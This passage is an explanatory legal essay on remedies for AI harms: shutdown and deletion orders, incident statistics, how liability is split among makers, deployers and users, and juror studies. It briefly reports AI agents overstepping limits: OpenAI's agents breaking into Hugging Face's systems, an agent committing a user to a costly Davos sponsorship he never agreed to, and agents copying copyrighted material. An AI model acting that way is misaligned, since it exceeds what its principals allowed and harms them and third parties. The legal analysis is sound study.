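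An order to change or shut down a machine can also affect owners who are not parties to the case. Suppose 50,000 households own the same robot and one of them sues the maker. The court can stop the maker from selling more, but the other 49,999 households own their robots and have had no chance to object. Lemley and Casey think a court may order the maker to send out changes, especially if owners can decline them. Courts in intellectual-property cases have ordered companies to delete infringing features from devices already in use. Lemley and Casey would not extend this to an "upgrade" whose only purpose is to disable the product.

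The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, has come closest to imposing a robot death penalty in practice. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the commission ordered it to delete the data derived from users' faces and any models or algorithms developed from the biometric data. Deleting only the data would have left the company with the software it had trained. A 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required deletion, and banned the company from using facial recognition in its shops and online for five years.

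Both companies settled, so neither order shows what a court would do over an owner's objections. The Everalbum order is closer to disgorgement than to a death penalty, because the company's wrong was in how it built the model. But the orders do show why regulators may prefer to delete a whole model, which avoids having to find one person's face inside it. Deletion is still hard to verify, as Perez points out, because model weights are easy to copy and an outsider may not recognise a retrained version. The commission relied on sworn statements from the companies. Rite Aid's five-year ban is easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a shop is using the technology.

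Permanent destruction may also be unnecessary. Lemley and Casey mention in a footnote that engineers could roll a machine back to a version that worked, and aviation regulators already do something similar. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020 but required specified corrections to every aircraft before it flew again. The grounding protected the public as fully as destroying the planes would have, and it gave Boeing a way to return them to service. Suspending a machine until it is fixed would be a better default for courts than deleting it.

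### A narrow order that affected everyone

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of organisations. The order was an export-control measure, and the government justified it by pointing to a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic had no means of separating its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, Americans included. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method in question. (Perez's account relies on Anthropic's statements and press reports, because the government has not published the order.)

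The order said exactly who had to lose access, and it would probably have satisfied a judge looking for specific terms. It became a general shutdown because Anthropic could not separate the users it covered from everyone else. The same could happen with an injunction that protected only the residents of one state or the plaintiffs in a class action. A judge should therefore ask, before signing, how finely the defendant can separate one user or use from another, and what it will do if it can't. People who lose access to an online service are also in a weaker position than the 49,999 households, because they don't own a robot that a court would be taking away.

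### How often anyone stops a harmful machine

Perez also tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 reports from a public database of AI incidents, and resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of the incidents. In 972 of those, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases. Government agencies stopped the system in 58, courts in 41, platforms and cloud providers in 34, and automatic cut-offs in 32.

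Courts stopped about 3% of the systems. Only 13 of their 41 orders rested on private-law claims such as tort and contract, the main subject of "Remedies for Robots". In one of those 13, an Italian court held in 2020 that Deliveroo's program for ranking its riders was discriminatory and had to change.

The 80% figure depends on what counts as a stop. Perez counted Uber's decision to suspend testing after the death in Tempe, but not a shopping mall's decision to put away its security robots within days of one hitting a child. The two models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of cases, and Perez resolved the rest. The database contains only reported incidents, so it probably misses many machines that somebody switched off before they did much damage.

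Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, found a similar pattern in a different database. Of 1,060 incidents, 4% led a company to discontinue a product or feature, and 15% led to a remedy of any kind. In 51%, those responsible at least made a statement. The researchers also used a language model to sort the cases and relied on public reports, so their study has some of the same weaknesses.

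Perez judged that in 632 of the 972 cases without a stop, one was possible but the means were missing. He classed the missing means as legal authority in 506 of these, though that number depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. For systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, such as self-driving cars, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A court could have halted a biased risk score if it had been willing to, but an injunction can't make a car recognise a hazard in time.

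Perez then examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop anything. That count understates governments' power, because he left out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. In 2023, California used one such law to suspend the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

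## Who should pay: the deployer, the maker or both?

Courts rarely stop a harmful machine, so most of its victims can hope only for money. Robots generally have no money to pay them, but Lemley and Casey think this is a small obstacle because someone built the robot and someone owns it. It is harder to say which of them should pay when several companies contributed to the machine. Lemley and Casey set liability law aside at the start of the article and return to it late with some suggestions, but they don't settle on a rule.

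Their example of split responsibility is the 2018 crash in Tempe. Uber's test car could drive itself in some conditions but relied on a backup driver to take over in an emergency. When a pedestrian walked out in front of it at night, neither the software nor the driver reacted, and the car hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. Perhaps the driver should have been watching, or perhaps Uber was unreasonable to expect a backup driver to stay alert. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame for a system they barely control. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

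Elsewhere Lemley and Casey use the same crash as an example of an easy case, because Uber arguably filled every role itself. Both descriptions are fair, because the split between driver and software matters a great deal to the driver but much less to the victim's family. Uber would normally be liable for a careless employee as well as for its own careless design. It settled with family members within weeks. Maker and deployer were also the same company when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Cases are harder when the maker and deployer are different companies.

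### When nobody was careless

Suppose a delivery robot has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 million injury, so the expected harm is $1,000 a year. If a $600 sensor would remove the risk, a company that leaves it out is negligent under Hand's test. A strictly liable company will buy the sensor too, because $600 is less than the $1,000 it expects to pay. If the only sensor that works costs $1,500, neither rule gives the company a reason to buy it. The injury then happens on average once in a thousand years of operation, and the company has to compensate the victim only under strict liability.

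The two rules therefore lead to the same precautions, as long as courts and companies get the figures right. They differ in who bears the remaining loss, which can affect whether a company runs the robot. If the robot earns $800 a year before accident costs, a company liable only for negligence will keep it running, while a strictly liable company will retire it.

Under negligence, a court has to work out the cost of the precaution and the probability of harm, which is difficult when no person wrote the machine's rules. Strict liability also leaves that calculation to the company, so the court only has to establish that the machine caused the injury. This is a large part of its appeal to Lemley and Casey, who would rather make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause than search for moral fault.

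Lemley and Casey would keep one role for fault, comparing the human's behaviour with the machine's and reducing the award when the human was partly to blame. In the California crash reports they cite, most collisions between self-driving cars and human drivers happened because the human ran into the self-driving car, often after it did something lawful but unexpected, such as stopping completely at a junction. If the self-driving car's company had to pay for these crashes too, careless drivers would escape the cost, and the company would gain little from safety spending that could not prevent them.

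New Zealand already compensates medical injuries through the kind of no-fault scheme that Lemley and Casey suggest for some robot accidents. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) favours strict or no-fault schemes where human and machine contributions are too entangled for anyone to trace the cause. A fund that charges every company the same levy would remove the financial reason to be careful, but a fund can instead base each company's levy on its fleet's injuries, which a regulator can count even when engineers can't explain them.

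### Judging a machine against its peers

Lemley and Casey suggest that if courts keep a fault test, it should compare a robot's safety with that of others of its type, a standard they call "robotic reasonableness". Ordinary negligence compares people with other people, whose behaviour changes slowly. The robot test would get stricter as machines improved, so a company running outdated software could become liable without changing anything. The law could protect companies whose machines are much safer than average, or hold companies liable for machines that lag behind.

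The protective version, which would shield unusually safe cars from liability, would leave their victims with nothing unless a fund paid them. That conflicts with another part of the article, where Lemley and Casey doubt that the law should deny injured people compensation just because the car that hit them was safer than a human driver.

If lagging companies are held liable, victims will struggle to prove causation. Suppose comparable fleets injure two people per million miles and one company's fleet injures three. One in three of that fleet's injuries is due to its being worse than its peers, but no victim can show that theirs was the extra one. Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, and a one-in-three chance falls short. On statistics alone, a victim could win only if the fleet's injury rate were more than twice its peers'. The law could instead make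 a lagging company pay for all the injuries its fleet causes, but then a tiny difference in safety ratings could decide whether it paid for all of them or none.

Recorded sensor data may provide evidence about one crash instead of a whole fleet. If a car stores what its sensors detected, engineers could test what rival software would have done in the same seconds. The comparison would never be exact, though, because different cars carry different sensors.

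### The deployer as employer

The closest existing model for making deployers pay is the rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), argues for applying it to AI by treating the machine as the employee. Mihailis Diamantis, in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), would apply it when a company substantially controls an algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The best argument for both proposals is that a company should not be able to reduce its liability by replacing a person with a program. For example, a shop that is liable when a clerk cheats customers should still be liable if software doing the clerk's job does the same.

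The analogy with employers is imperfect, however, because a victim normally has to show that the employee did something wrong before the employer is liable. If a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road too late for anyone to stop, the employer owes nothing. If a robot were driving, the court would have to decide whether the robot was careless, a question Lemley and Casey call "much less meaningful as applied to a robot".

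A peer standard, under which a court would ask whether a comparable machine would have avoided the accident, could fill this gap. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott instead compares the machine with a reasonable person. Abbott would replace strict liability with negligence when a company can show that its machine is safer than such a person. Suppose a careful human driver causes $1,000 of expected harm a year and a robot causes $500. If the company is liable for the human only in negligence but strictly liable for the robot, it would expect to pay no damages for the human and $500 a year for the robot, so it may keep the human even though the robot would halve the harm.

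This objection is strong against applying strict liability only to machines, but weaker against strict liability in general, which the economist Steven Shavell would extend to common activities such as driving. Strict liability also avoids the gap in the employer analogy, because no one has to ask whether the machine did wrong. But it holds a deployer to a harsher rule than an ordinary employer, because the deployer pays for harm even when there was no wrongdoing.

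Deployers can also object that they did not choose what the machine did and could not have foreseen it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request was lawful and general, and the user had no practical way to supervise each step. Copyright law's own form of vicarious liability depends on the right and ability to supervise, so Mukherjee and Chang conclude that a claim against the user on that basis would fail.

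A delivery company answers for a driver who runs a red light, even though no manager told the driver to do it, because the company chose to run its business through drivers, profits from their work and can decide whom to hire and what to let them do. A deployer can make similar choices about its machine's tasks and permissions. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) explains that Lior also argues AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when nobody could have predicted the particular one. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but points out that it doesn't divide the blame between the user and the developer.

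Even an employer usually isn't liable for what an employee does on personal business. Yao compares this to an AI agent that strays from its task. In one of Yao's cases, from the *New York Times*, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the Davos forum. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The agent was still trying to get him to Davos, so this doesn't seem like personal business, but he had never agreed to spend that much. Yao wants courts to use the agent's logs to find where it left its task. If it did leave the task, Yao would apply strict product liability, which moves the claim to the maker.

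### Makers, and deployers who can't pay

The maker usually knows most about how a machine fails and can repair every copy, which many owners can't do. It can also insure against accidents and add the cost to the price. These were arguments for product liability long before AI, and they fit the case of a household that buys a sealed robot.

Maker liability works less well when accidents depend on how people use the machine. Suppose one deployer's use causes $500 of expected harm a year and another's causes $1,500. A maker that pays for all the harm and can't tell the deployers apart will add $1,000 to both prices. The careful deployer then subsidises the careless one, which saves nothing by taking more care. The victim must also prove a defect, and the maker can blame a later modification or training data that someone else supplied. Lemley and Casey note that courts have been reluctant even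 to call insecure software defective.

A deployer may, however, be unable to pay. Lemley and Casey write in a footnote that as AI systems become easier to build, more of the people and companies behind them will have too little money to satisfy a judgment, which will be a reason to hold the manufacturer liable. This affects safety as well as compensation. If the delivery robot's deployer has only $50,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million judgment costs it an expected $50, so it has no financial reason to buy the $600 sensor. Compulsory insurance could fix this while leaving the deployer liable, provided the insurer charged more for dangerous use.

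Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose giving AI agents assets of their own. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI agents would run it. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A digital certificate would tie each of its actions to the corporation and its owners. Arbel and colleagues argue that holding humans liable is not enough, because owners often can't predict or monitor what an agent does. They compare relying on human liability alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murders but not the murderer.

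Their proposal also answers one of Lemley and Casey's doubts about deterrence, that a machine may not care about money. An agent pursuing almost any long-term goal needs money and computing power, and a damages award would leave it with less of both. This works only for agents that plan ahead and try to protect their resources. It would not deter a parole program, and it would do little to deter an agent that needs all its money for one task. An A-corp could also be as short of money as any other small company, so victims would still need an insurer or an owner to pay.

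### Where jurors put the machine's share

Juries often have to divide fault by percentages, and a machine can't be one of the parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the blame people would have given the machine. They recruited 199 people in the United States through the research site Prolific and asked each to judge two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

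Participants first divided fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again without it. (Nguyen and colleagues call the company the "deployer" and don't distinguish it from the developer. "Provider" is clearer here, because the user, such as the editor who gave the manuscript to an AI system, is also putting the machine to use.)

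Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69, or 36%, gave the AI some fault at least once. They did so in 97 of 389 usable judgments. People who thought of AI as having a mind were hardly more likely to blame it. Three participants began with identical figures for the leaked manuscript and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Provider | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
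| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the provider. Juror B raised everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C added more than the AI's share to the victim and the user, so the provider ended up with less blame than before. If the loss is $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share, the provider owes $55,000 under Juror A's split, $47,000 under Juror B's and $30,000 under Juror C's. The victim can recover at most $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000, respectively.

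Compared with Juror A's approach, participants shifted some of the AI's blame in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%), to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. This measure counts scaling up like Juror B as a shift, although many people would consider it neutral. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for scaling up, participants still moved extra blame to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). No group repeated the exercise with the AI still on the list, so some of the movement may reflect participants changing their minds for other reasons. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate.

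Suppose the law added the AI's share of fault to the provider's, as it adds an employee's share to the employer's. The provider's 40% in the table would become 55%. In some states, a defendant with more than half the fault may have to pay the other defendants' shares as well. If the user had no money, the provider could then owe $90,000 instead of $55,000. A Pennsylvania court has combined shares this way for a human employee, adding the employee's 19% to the employer's 45%, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold.

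The analogy alone doesn't decide who the employer is, though. If the AI was working for the editor, the editor is responsible for the extra 15%. The court also has to determine how large the AI's share is, whichever party bears it. If the verdict form leaves out the AI, jurors can reassign its share of the blame before the judge sees it. The experiment didn't test two alternatives. The form could include the AI and have the judge transfer its share afterwards, or the judge could tell jurors to treat the AI's acts as the responsible party's own.

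Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for providers and users who were careless, which lets the victim collect the full award from either one. If the user had no money, the victim would get $75,000 from the provider under Juror C's figures, instead of $30,000. But the rule doesn't restore the damages a victim loses when jurors shift blame to the victim.

Jurors might also be tempted to invent fault in a rich defendant, so in the last stage the researchers explained various liability rules and showed participants what the percentages of fault they had assigned would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold where the payout jumps, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the provider's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the figure that triggered full liability, after assuming there had been a safety assurance that the case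 never mentioned. Many judgments started far from the relevant threshold, so the experiment gives only modest reassurance about closer cases.

### The law in December 2026

California's AB 316 limits the defenses of both makers and deployers. As Yao explains, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law does not adopt employer-style liability, however. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim, and defendants can still dispute causation or point to someone else's fault.

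In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the maker of software that screens job applicants, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability after more than 100 rejections. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the agent of the employers using its software. Agency law usually makes an employer liable for what its agent does, but on this theory the maker could be liable alongside the employers. The judge did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

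Nguyen and colleagues note that a Colorado law taking effect in January 2027 requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. This requirement applies to certain state discrimination claims about automated decisions.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive puts liability mainly on makers. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove a defect but not carelessness, and courts may presume the defect in some technically complex cases. The directive does not cover deployers that only use the software, which remain under national law, but a deployer that substantially modifies it can be liable as its manufacturer. If two companies in the supply chain are liable for the same harm, the victim can recover full compensation from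 either, leaving the companies to divide the cost between themselves.
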